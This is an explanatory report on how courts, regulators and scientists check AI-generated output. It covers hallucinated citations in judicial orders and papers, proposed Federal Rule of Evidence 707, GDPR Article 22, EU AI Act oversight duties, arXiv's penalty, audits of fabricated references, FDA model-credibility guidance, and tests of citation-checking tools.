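In 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey also withdrew an opinion with made-up citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) attributes the two judges' errors to an intern and a law clerk who used generative AI. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a state judge in Oklahoma told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research himself and that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases. A policy that covers only clerks and interns would not have applied to him.

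A judge may also adopt errors from a party's draft, since American judges often let one side prepare a proposed order. In *Payne v. State*, which Georgia's Supreme Court decided in May 2026, a prosecutor largely wrote the order denying a new trial to a woman serving a life sentence for murder. The order cited cases that did not exist and real cases that did not support the point. The prosecutor admitted that she had not independently verified the AI-generated citations in her briefs or the proposed order.

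Georgia's Supreme Court vacated an order and suspended a lawyer's right to practise before it. The court also urged trial judges to review proposed orders knowing that AI may have helped write them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia High Court Admonishes D.A.’s Office* (2026). Comparing a proposed order with the same lawyer's brief is a poor check because both may contain errors from the same AI tool.

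Official guidance is fairly general. In July 2025 the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent federal courts interim guidance that lets judges and staff use AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. Under this guidance, anyone who uses an AI tool, or approves work made with one, should verify the output and is accountable for it. The Office left more detailed policies to each court. In England and Wales, the senior judiciary's guidance, revised in October 2025, accepts AI for summarising text and for administrative work but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis. Judges there are personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name.

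More guidance of this kind would probably not have prevented the Mississippi error. Wingate's chambers already had a review process but issued the draft without following it. Making the process hard to skip would be more useful. For example, the clerk's office could refuse to docket an order unless the judge has approved that exact version and named the people who checked its parties, quotations, facts and citations.

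### Deciding whether to admit AI output as evidence

A judge can verify her own draft by comparing it with the case file. But if a party offers a program's opinion that two photographs show the same person, the file may not show whether the opinion is right. The judge has to assess how the program reached its opinion and how well it performs, so she relies more on validation than on verification.

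Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering expert testimony in a US federal court must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four requirements. The questions in the right-hand column apply these requirements to a face-recognition match.

| Rule 702 requirement | What the judge could ask |
|---|---|
| (a) The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact | Does the match tell jurors more than they could see by comparing the photographs? |
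| (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data | Is the camera image sharp enough to support a comparison? |
| (c) The testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods | How often did the system match the wrong person in tests? |
| (d) The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case | Did the tests use images like this one, and did the operator use the same settings? |

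A system can satisfy (c) but fail (d). For example, a system that performs well on passport photographs may be useless on a dark frame from a car park camera, and a low average error rate would not show this.

State courts apply their own rules but face the same problem. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case about a trust, an expert on damages had used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculations. He could not recall his prompts or explain how the tool worked. The judge himself asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular fund would have grown to, then repeated the question on other computers, and got three answers ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000. They differed by only about 0.3%, but a calculation of this kind should give the same answer every time. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence, and that a court should hold a hearing on its reliability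 before admitting it.

### The proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, so it clearly applies when an expert relies on an AI tool. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a party submits the output with a technical certificate, or through an employee who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, describes the concern that a tool's unreliability may be hidden inside the program (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026).

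In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish a new Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department's representative opposed. The draft would allow a court to admit "machine-generated evidence" without an expert only if the evidence met the four requirements of Rule 702. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments. The committee published the draft in August 2025, partly to find out whether the courts needed such a rule.

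A few commenters on the rule thought there was no problem to address yet and wanted to wait to see how AI develops. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some wanted the rule to have its own requirements instead of borrowing those of Rule 702, but then the same output would face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

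Some commenters also wanted to require an expert in every case. Others argued that unbiased validation tests could show that a tool is reliable without one, and that future systems might even validate themselves. Good test data is probably better evidence of an error rate than an expert's general assurance. But someone still has to explain whether the tests resemble the case at hand, and a judge without technical training will usually need help with that.

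In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and redrafted it. The new version keeps the four requirements but applies them to "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The party offering the evidence must give the other side reasonable notice and must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court may accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". The rule would not cover facts beyond reasonable dispute, which a judge can accept without proof.

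The draft requires an expert even though it is a rule about evidence without one. Its title refers to evidence "presented at trial," so a party could presumably use the expert to satisfy the judge beforehand and not call her before the jury. Hiring an expert would be expensive for a small litigant. For a criminal defendant identified by a face-recognition system, the requirement might be the main protection against a bad match.

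Another option is to treat AI output as hearsay, but the committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply. The rule generally excludes a statement made outside court if a party offers it to prove that what it says is true, because the other side cannot question the speaker. The remedy is to let the other side cross-examine the speaker, which is not possible with a program.

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that machine output has dangers similar to those of hearsay but needs its own safeguards, including disclosure before trial and access to the system. The redrafted rule requires notice but does not mention access. This is a serious limitation, because an opponent who cannot run the tool cannot repeat a test like the one in *Weber*.

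The committee planned to study the redraft further at its next meeting, along with the separate problem of deepfakes, which are convincing forgeries made with AI. No version of Rule 707 is in force. A statute requires the Supreme Court to send a new evidence rule to Congress by 1 May, and the rule cannot take effect before 1 December of the same year. Even if the committee had approved the redraft in autumn 2026, the rule could not have bound judges before December 2027.

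Until then, judges can use the general rules. Under Rule 901, a party can authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process produces an accurate result. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger that it will mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value. A judge can use both rules to ask for most of the information in the table above, but she has more discretion to admit the evidence without it.

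### When a signature counts as a human decision

Officials who use an AI score usually look at the score and the file and then sign, without holding a hearing on whether the score is reliable. European data-protection law therefore has a rule about whether a person really made the decision.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply to decisions that a contract makes necessary, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

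An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having a person sign off on a computer's decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies a computer's assessment without actually influencing the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This distinction is close to the one between substantive and ceremonial review, but this one has legal consequences.

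The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score calculated by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

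The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but only the agency would know how it had calculated the score, and it would not have to disclose this. The judgment does not specify how much influence counts as "strongly", so a lender that departs from the score in one case out of ten cannot be sure whether it still relies on the score "strongly".

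The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

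The Act also allows more automation than the EU rule. An organisation may generally make significant decisions without human involvement unless they rely on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. It must tell people about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers how organisations build and run oversight. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include tools that assess eligibility for public benefits or help judges research and interpret facts and law.

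Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, though awareness may not remove the bias.

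Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a benefits office. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Neither article applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

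### An official who signs 200 cases a day

Suppose a benefits official receives 200 applications a day, each with a score and a recommendation to approve or refuse. He opens and signs every case but has never changed an outcome. If he works for seven and a half hours without a break, he has two minutes and 15 seconds for each case.

He may be reading the cases despite his record of agreement. If the tool is wrong in one case in 1,000 and he catches 60% of its errors, he would find nothing to correct on about 89% of days. If it is wrong in 5% of cases, he would find nothing to correct on only about 0.2% of days. If he also raised a false alarm in 2% of correct cases, he would make about four changes a day even if the tool were perfect. Years without a change are therefore strong evidence that he is following the score, unless the tool is almost always right and he almost never raises a false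 alarm.

Under the GDPR guidelines, the official's decisions would very probably count as solely automated. He may have the authority to change an outcome, but he has no visible influence on the results, and the office would struggle to show that he considers all the relevant data. The time he needs depends on the file. Two minutes may be enough for a one-page renewal, but not for a disability claim with 40 pages of medical records.

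*SCHUFA* could cause a further difficulty if an outside contractor calculates the scores. Every outcome follows the score, so the contractor might be making the decisions under Article 22. The judgment was about loans, and a court might treat benefits differently. But if the judgment did apply to benefits, asking the official to read more slowly might not be enough, because the Court considered how much weight the score carried. The office would need evidence that the file sometimes outweighs the score. Experiments with judges suggest that even an official who reads everything may give the score too much weight.

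The official would probably fail the UK test too, but the consequences would be milder. The office could often continue to decide automatically, as long as it told applicants it was doing so and offered them human intervention. It could not sensibly send their objections back to the same official for another two-minute review.

The AI Act might do less to stop the official. The provider could supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a button to reverse the recommendation. The office could train him and give him written authority to use the button. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per case or requires anyone to measure how often he catches the tool's errors. A regulator could still argue that oversight at this speed is not effective, or that "necessary support" includes enough time. Critics of such laws worry that formal compliance will make a bad tool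 look acceptable.

If each case needs 15 minutes, one official can decide 30 a day, and the office would need seven people instead of one. An office that cannot afford them could acknowledge that its decisions are automated, find a legal basis for automating them, and assign its staff to the cases that applicants contest. Applicants would then at least know that nobody had examined their case and that they had to ask for a person to review it.

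## What scientists must check before publishing or submitting to a regulator

An applicant who loses a benefit has a reason to contest the decision, but people harmed by a false reference in a scientific paper may never learn that it was false. Science therefore relies mainly on authors to check their own work, with editors and peer reviewers as a second check. A company that uses an AI model to support a decision about a drug must do more than check individual outputs. It must also show medicines regulators that the model is accurate enough for that decision.

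### What authors are responsible for

Everyone who signs a scientific paper is responsible for everything in it, however it was produced. arXiv, the main website for preprints (papers posted before peer review) in physics, mathematics and computer science, holds each author individually responsible. Authors may use generative AI, but they must report any significant use and cannot list the tool as an author. A researcher who leaves the references to a co-author or a chatbot is still responsible for them, much as a lawyer is responsible for a brief they signed after a paralegal checked it.

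Authors have to confirm that each reference exists and that it supports the sentence citing it. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools, and found none invented. Such tools retrieve records of real papers and use ordinary code to check the citations against them. But they can still cite a real paper for a claim it does not make. Authors also have to compare the numbers in the text with their data and rerun any analysis an AI tool wrote.

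Checking references is the simplest step, and many researchers skip it. *GhostCite*, a study cited by Tay, surveyed 97 researchers, and 41.5% said they copied ready-formatted references into their papers without checking them.

### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model had generated. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include fabricated references and comments left behind by the model, such as a note to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers. He argued that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

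A moderator must document the problem and the section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes the penalty, according to Dietterich's explanation in Slashdot. One offence is enough, though authors can appeal. Penalised authors cannot submit to arXiv for a year. After that, arXiv will accept their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them first.

arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described the second stage as less absolute. He told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv requires peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts the restriction after three such submissions. The magazine describes the penalty as a way of enforcing existing policy. It is in force, but Tay points out that Dietterich announced it in a thread on X and not on a formal arXiv page, which makes the exact terms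 hard for an author to look up.

arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. If someone added a colleague's name without asking, arXiv treats this as serious misconduct and would generally refer it to the institutions concerned. It would not suspend a whole collaboration of thousands of physicists because one member posted a paper without clearance. It would leave the main sanction to the collaboration, though it might also suspend that member.

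A fabricated reference is good evidence that nobody checked it, but weaker evidence that the author used AI. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) points out that authors can pick up false entries from Google Scholar or reference-management software. It argues against immediate penalties and in favor of giving authors tools to check papers before submission. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that one invented reference in a conference paper had already appeared in an early version of someone else's preprint. A leftover chatbot comment is much harder to explain innocently. In either case, though, the author cited a paper without opening it, so the origin of a false reference matters little to a reader.

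People also disagree about how much one false reference should reduce trust in the rest of a paper. A mathematical proof can be correct even if its introduction cites a paper that does not exist. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) objects that saying so suggests some invented evidence will be tolerated and tempts authors to keep taking chances. Dietterich's claim that nothing in such a paper can be trusted is too strong as a statement about every result, but it is more convincing as a rule for moderators, who can't repeat the experiments and have to judge the authors' care from what they can see.

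### Whether arXiv can enforce it

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv's ban can work at scale. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he points out that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals, possibly for thousands of papers a year. If arXiv acts on only a few of them, careless authors have little reason to change.

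The numbers support his concern. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that papers posted to arXiv in August 2025 contained 3,353 fabricated references. If each affected paper had two, moderators would have had to document almost 1,700 papers from that month alone. arXiv uses software to find suspect papers and takes complaints from readers, but Sigurðsson says such software is useful only for a short time, because AI tools evolve and authors adapt.

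Anna Abalkina, a research-integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, replied that science has many rules and few ways to enforce them. She sees the ban as aimed mainly at paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and notes that legitimate authors can appeal. Even partial enforcement affects frequent offenders most. If arXiv caught one affected paper in 50, an author who submitted one such paper would have a 2% chance of a ban, and an author who submitted ten would have an 18% chance. A paper mill could avoid this higher risk if it can use a new name each time. The ban will probably deter some authors, but it can't replace checking the references in each submission.

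### How common fabricated references are

Four studies from 2026 measured fabricated references in different ways. The Columbia audit led by Maxim Topaz, which *The Lancet* published in May, found the most individual fabricated references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the audit's method.

| Study | Papers examined | What the researchers counted | Result |
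|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | References that did not match the record under their own identifier and whose titles were in none of four databases | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers in four collections, from 2020 onwards | Titles missing from the databases, beyond the share missing before language models | An estimated 146,932 references in 2025 |
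| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences, 2024 and 2025 | References that software flagged and a person then could not find | 295 papers |
| Ansari | 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025 | References that a detection company's software flagged and its staff confirmed | 100 references in 53 papers |

In the Columbia audit, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023. The share rose to one in 458 for 2025, and by early 2026 (the data cover seven weeks) it had reached one in 277, about ten times the 2023 level. The twelvefold rise mentioned in news reports is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from four in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025.

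Some of the 4,046 references the audit flagged as fabricated may be genuine. CIDRAP gives the system's precision as 91%. If that rate holds for the final list, about 360 were flagged wrongly. The audit probably missed many other fabricated references. It left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, according to HealthDay, and Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated precision but not recall. The audit also could not show whether a given reference came from a chatbot, a paper mill or deliberate misconduct.

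Zhao and colleagues searched for 111 million reference titles in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large indexes of research, and used a language model to remove web pages and other non-academic sources. They then looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some titles are always missing because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes, so the researchers measured the share that was missing before language models became common and counted only the later excess. This method does not classify individual references. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) and 1.91% on SSRN (mostly social science and law). The figure of 146,932 assumes that these trends continued to the end of the year.

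Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, about twice as many as the Columbia team found in more than three years. The Columbia count is lower partly because the team studied only the open-access part of that archive and required stronger proof for each reference. Zhao and colleagues also assume that other causes of missing titles have stayed constant since 2022. If authors have begun citing more obscure sources, the estimate is too high. However, the researchers ignored small errors in titles and found more missing references in fields that use AI more, which supports their estimate. The Columbia count is best treated as a minimum, and Zhao's as a rough guide to the scale. Both studies found a steep rise from mid-2024.

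Sakai and colleagues examined papers from the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose members develop and study language models. Their software compared references with several databases and flagged 2,950 papers, which they then checked by hand. Only one flagged paper in ten contained a fabricated reference. The number of affected papers rose from 20 (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025. The true numbers are probably higher because the software checked only references that mentioned an ACL conference or arXiv.

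The Columbia audit found 2,810 papers with fabricated references, and 91% of them had only one or two. A spot check of a single paper is therefore likely to miss them. If one reference in a list of 40 is fabricated, someone who checks five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it.

### What peer review catches

Three to five expert reviewers had read each of the 53 NeurIPS papers. Some of the fabricated references were crude, including one credited to "John Smith and Jane Doe". Others had a working link to a real but different paper, so a reviewer who clicked the link without reading the title would miss the fabrication. The data came from GPTZero, a company with an interest in promoting its detection tool, and Ansari was the only person who classified the references. The study covers only accepted papers, so it can't show how many fabrications reviewers caught.

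Zhao and colleagues examined the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. They estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there after editors, reviewers and the authors had worked on the papers. arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists, let through an estimated 78.8%.

Journals also rarely correct these errors after publication. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected. His team recommends that publishers check references automatically before peer review, which makes sense because looking up a title takes no expertise. Reviewers could then spend their time checking whether the cited work supports the argument.

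A person still needs to check the references that automatic tools flag. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five programs on 104 references, of which 33 were fabricated or otherwise faulty. The most sensitive program caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. The ACL still found such checks worthwhile in 2026, when checking the final versions of accepted papers revealed citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 of them.

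### Peer reviewers who use AI

Unlike authors, peer reviewers must keep someone else's unpublished work confidential. Under the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many medical journals follow, reviewers must ask the journal's permission before using AI and must not upload a manuscript to a tool that cannot guarantee confidentiality. These recommendations are in force, but each journal decides how to apply them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) went further in June 2023 and barred its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse an application or write a critique.

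Even if the journal permits AI tools, the reviewer must still check their output. If a tool reports that a trial had no control group, the reviewer has to look for one in the manuscript, because an editor might reject the paper for that reason. The author can point out the mistake only after receiving the decision. A breach of confidentiality is worse in one respect, because no later check can undo it.

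### AI in systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers and assesses all the research on a question using a method chosen in advance. Doctors and guideline writers rely on these reviews instead of reading every study, so errors in the evidence are especially harmful. The Columbia audit found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles of all kinds, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers.

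Cochrane, the best-known producer of systematic reviews in medicine, adopted a joint position on AI in 2025 with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. It allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it does not undermine the review's rigour, but they remain responsible for the result. They must report any use in which a tool makes or suggests a judgment, which would include deciding that a trial is irrelevant or poorly conducted but not correcting spelling.

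Scientists must show that a tool does no harm, which is hard to do. Suppose a tool screens 5,000 abstracts and discards 4,500. Scientists can read the 500 that remain, confirm that each is relevant, and still miss the one trial that found a serious side effect. They need to know the tool's recall for a question like theirs, and they can learn this only by testing the tool on studies whose relevance people have already judged.

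### How the FDA assesses an AI model

Companies that submit AI-generated evidence about a drug also have to test the model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a way to decide how much testing is enough in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover drug discovery, or the use of AI to draft a submission if the drafting does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

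The FDA defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, based on evidence. A company establishes it in seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest, which is the specific question the company has to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role in answering it.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible in that role.
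5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its role.

Model risk combines how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence (model influence) and how much harm a wrong decision could do (decision consequence). It is not the chance that the model is wrong, so even an accurate model can carry a high risk.

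Suppose a company sells an epilepsy drug for adults and wants to set a dose for children aged two to five. Its AI model predicts the level of the drug in a child's blood from age, weight and kidney function. The company could use the model in two ways.

| Step | With blood samples from 60 children | With no other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which dose gives these children a safe and effective blood level? | The same |
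| Context of use | The predictions supplement the measured levels | The predictions alone determine the dose |
| Model influence | Moderate | High |
| Decision consequence | High, because too much of the drug could be dangerous and too little could allow seizures | The same |
| Model risk | Moderate | High |

If the model's predictions were 30% too low, the blood samples would probably show this before the company chose a dose. Without the samples, the first sign of the error might be a child with an overdose. The model and the possible harm are the same in both cases, but the risk is higher without the samples because nothing else would expose the error before children took the drug.

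The assessment plan should be stricter for the second use. The company would describe the model, its training and its data, then test it on children whose data the company had not used to build it. The plan might require in advance that 90% of predictions fall within 20% of the measured level, and report results for the youngest children separately. But the company has no measurements of this drug in young children, so it would have to use test data from similar drugs and justify the comparison. If the evidence was too weak, the company could collect some blood samples after all, so that the decision relied less on the model.

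Having a pharmacologist approve each prediction would reduce the risk only if she had other data on the child's blood level or could recognise an implausible result. Otherwise, she would have no independent evidence, and the decision would still depend on the model.

The FDA's text, published in January 2025, was still a draft in June 2026, according to the agency's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Even a final version would be a recommendation, and companies could use another method that met the law. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which include basing the approach on risk (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). These principles are published guidance, but they do not make the FDA's draft final.

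### The EU's draft rules for making medicines

Manufacturers use AI for tasks such as inspecting vials for defects. The EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules do not yet have a section devoted to AI, but regulators published a draft, Annex 22, in July 2025. According to ECA Academy's *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*, the draft would require a manufacturer to define what a model is for, test it on suitable data, and monitor it in use, with human review where necessary.

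The draft lets a manufacturer test a model less if the model only advises an operator, but the manufacturer must then keep records of the operator's review. For a critical process, the operator may have to review or test every output. Reduced testing is reasonable only if the operator catches most of the model's errors. If a model misjudges 2% of vials and the operator catches 60% of those errors, the process still misjudges 0.8% of vials, even if the operator never overrules a correct judgment. Records that show only that someone approved each vial would not reveal this error rate.

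The draft is much stricter about generative AI. It would bar language models from critical uses, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data. It would also bar other models that keep learning or can give different answers to the same input from these uses. A language model could still help with less critical work, such as drafting training material, if a qualified person made sure that the output was suitable. But the draft would not allow a language model to be used to decide whether a batch of medicine is safe to release, even with human review.

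*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) explains why language models fit poorly with the draft's tests. A manufacturer has to show that the test data are independent of the training data, but the developers of language models seldom disclose what they trained on. The probabilities a language model calculates also don't measure whether its statements are true. These are good reasons to be cautious, but if both uses counted as critical, a complete ban would treat a model that only suggests which records an inspector should read first the same as one that approves a batch alone. The FDA's draft would distinguish them by how much the decision depends on the model.

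Many respondents to the EU consultation wanted to allow generative AI, and the EMA is reassessing the ban, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The EMA arranged a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 on possible safeguards, including human oversight. Regulators have finished reviewing the comments, and Scilife, a software vendor, reports that they aimed to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. Another vendor's guide, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), still treated the annex as a draft on 19 October. Until the Commission adopts a text, manufacturers cannot know whether generative AI will remain banned or, if it is allowed, what human review it will require.

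## How to check a single AI output

Much of the checking that lawyers, judges and scientists have to do consists of finding out whether a cited source exists and supports the claim attached to it. The same five questions work for court decisions and journal articles. Extracted numbers, data analyses and mathematical proofs need different checks.

### Five questions for a cited claim

A reviewer should ask these questions in order, since the early ones are usually the quickest and a source that fails one of them needs no further checking.

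1. Does the source exist? Search for the title or case name, then separately for the citation or identifier, and confirm that both lead to the same document.
2. Is the quotation exact? Find the words in the source, on the page cited, and compare them.
3. Does the source support the claim? Read enough to learn what the court decided or the study measured, and whether it applies here.
4. Is it still good law, or has the journal retracted the paper? Look up what has happened to the source since publication.
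5. What contrary source did the tool leave out? Search for decisions or studies that reached the opposite conclusion.

When a source fails a check, the reviewer has to find another one or remove the claim. Deleting only the citation or the quotation marks leaves the unsupported claim in place, as happened in the corrected Delaware brief.

Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks an AI tool what a landlord must do when the heating fails, and gets the paragraph below. The whole example is invented, including the cases described as real.

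> Under *Harlow v. Denby* (2019), a landlord who knows that the heating has failed must repair it within seven days. The court in *Prior v. Castell* (2014) called heating "an absolute necessity of modern life". Under *Oakes v. Marsh* (2016), the tenant may withhold rent until the landlord makes the repair, and *Lindqvist v. Bell* (2008) allows her to recover the cost of a hotel. *Ruiz v. Northgate* (2021) prevents a landlord from using a lease clause to avoid these duties.

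| Case | Fails at | What is wrong | What a hurried reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harlow* | Question 1 | The case does not exist | An ordinary name, a recent date and exactly the rule she wanted |
| *Prior* | Question 2 | The judge wrote "a practical necessity in winter" | A real case about heating and a quotation that sounds like a judge |
| *Oakes* | Question 3 | The judge summarised the tenant's argument about rent, then rejected it | A real case that contains the words "may withhold rent" |
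| *Lindqvist* | Question 4 | A higher court overruled it in 2017 | A real case that held exactly what the paragraph claims |
| *Ruiz* | Question 5 | The same court enforced such a clause in 2023 | A real, current case that supports the claim |

Searching for the case names would expose only the problem with *Harlow*. Searching *Oakes* for "withhold rent" could falsely reassure the lawyer, because she would find the phrase and might stop reading before the judge rejects the argument. Reading all of *Lindqvist* would not reveal its problem, because an opinion from 2008 cannot mention one from 2017. *Ruiz* passes every check of what the tool wrote, so she can find the problem only by searching for cases the tool did not mention.

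Failures at question 3 are common. Demir reports in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) that 933 of the 2,203 court matters in Charlotin's database in mid-October 2026 involved a real authority cited for a point it does not support. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had seen this with the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis. The defender described asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity and getting a reasonable-sounding answer that cited a real case, but the case did not say what the tool claimed.

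A source can also state a rule correctly but not be binding on the court hearing the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation is reliable only if the authority supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the case. For example, a decision from a neighbouring state might describe the tenant's rights accurately but not bind the judge who hears her case.

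For question 4, a chatbot's own answer is weak evidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law. Each chatbot got at least 80% right on the 20 problems about forming a contract. On ten problems about court orders to perform a contract, where Parliament changed the law in 2018, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. The law in this area was also unsettled, because in late 2024 India's Supreme Court had recalled a 2022 ruling on the change. Ten problems is a small sample, and the prompt demanded a definite verdict, which may have discouraged the chatbots from expressing doubt.

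A lawyer can answer question 4 better with a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case, such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw. She still has to read any later decision that criticises the case, because it may reject a different point from the one she needs. A scientist should check the paper's page on the journal's own site, since a saved PDF will not show a later retraction.

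### What citation-checking software can do

Software can do much of the checking for questions 1 and 2, which involve matching text against a record. For questions 3 and 5, it can suggest relevant passages and contrary sources, but a reader has to decide whether a passage supports the claim and whether a contrary source matters.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well AI systems find errors in legal citations. They took 1,000 passages from American appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them, such as a false page number or a quotation with one or two words changed. They added 300 AI-written summaries of real cases, most of them wrong. The systems could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

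GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors in the 390 passages set aside for testing when it had search tools, and 58.2% without them. With the tools, it found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. No system did well on page numbers because free databases often lack the official ones. CourtListener also has no information on whether a case is still good law, so reviewers need the paid services for question 4.

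False alarms were a bigger problem. Only 40.8% of GPT-5's flags pointed to a real error. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was right on 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the errors. A carefully written brief would have fewer errors, so a larger share of the flags would probably be false.

Some false alarms occurred because a real case was missing from the database. The test passages contained 132 correct citations that searches of CourtListener did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A failed search in one free database is therefore a reason to look elsewhere, but not enough evidence to accuse someone of inventing a case.

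An unflagged citation may also be one the software never checked. Liu and colleagues allowed each system 30 steps per passage, and in 36.7% of the missed errors they examined for GPT-5, it had run out of steps first. A checking tool should therefore list which citations it confirmed, which it flagged and which it did not reach.

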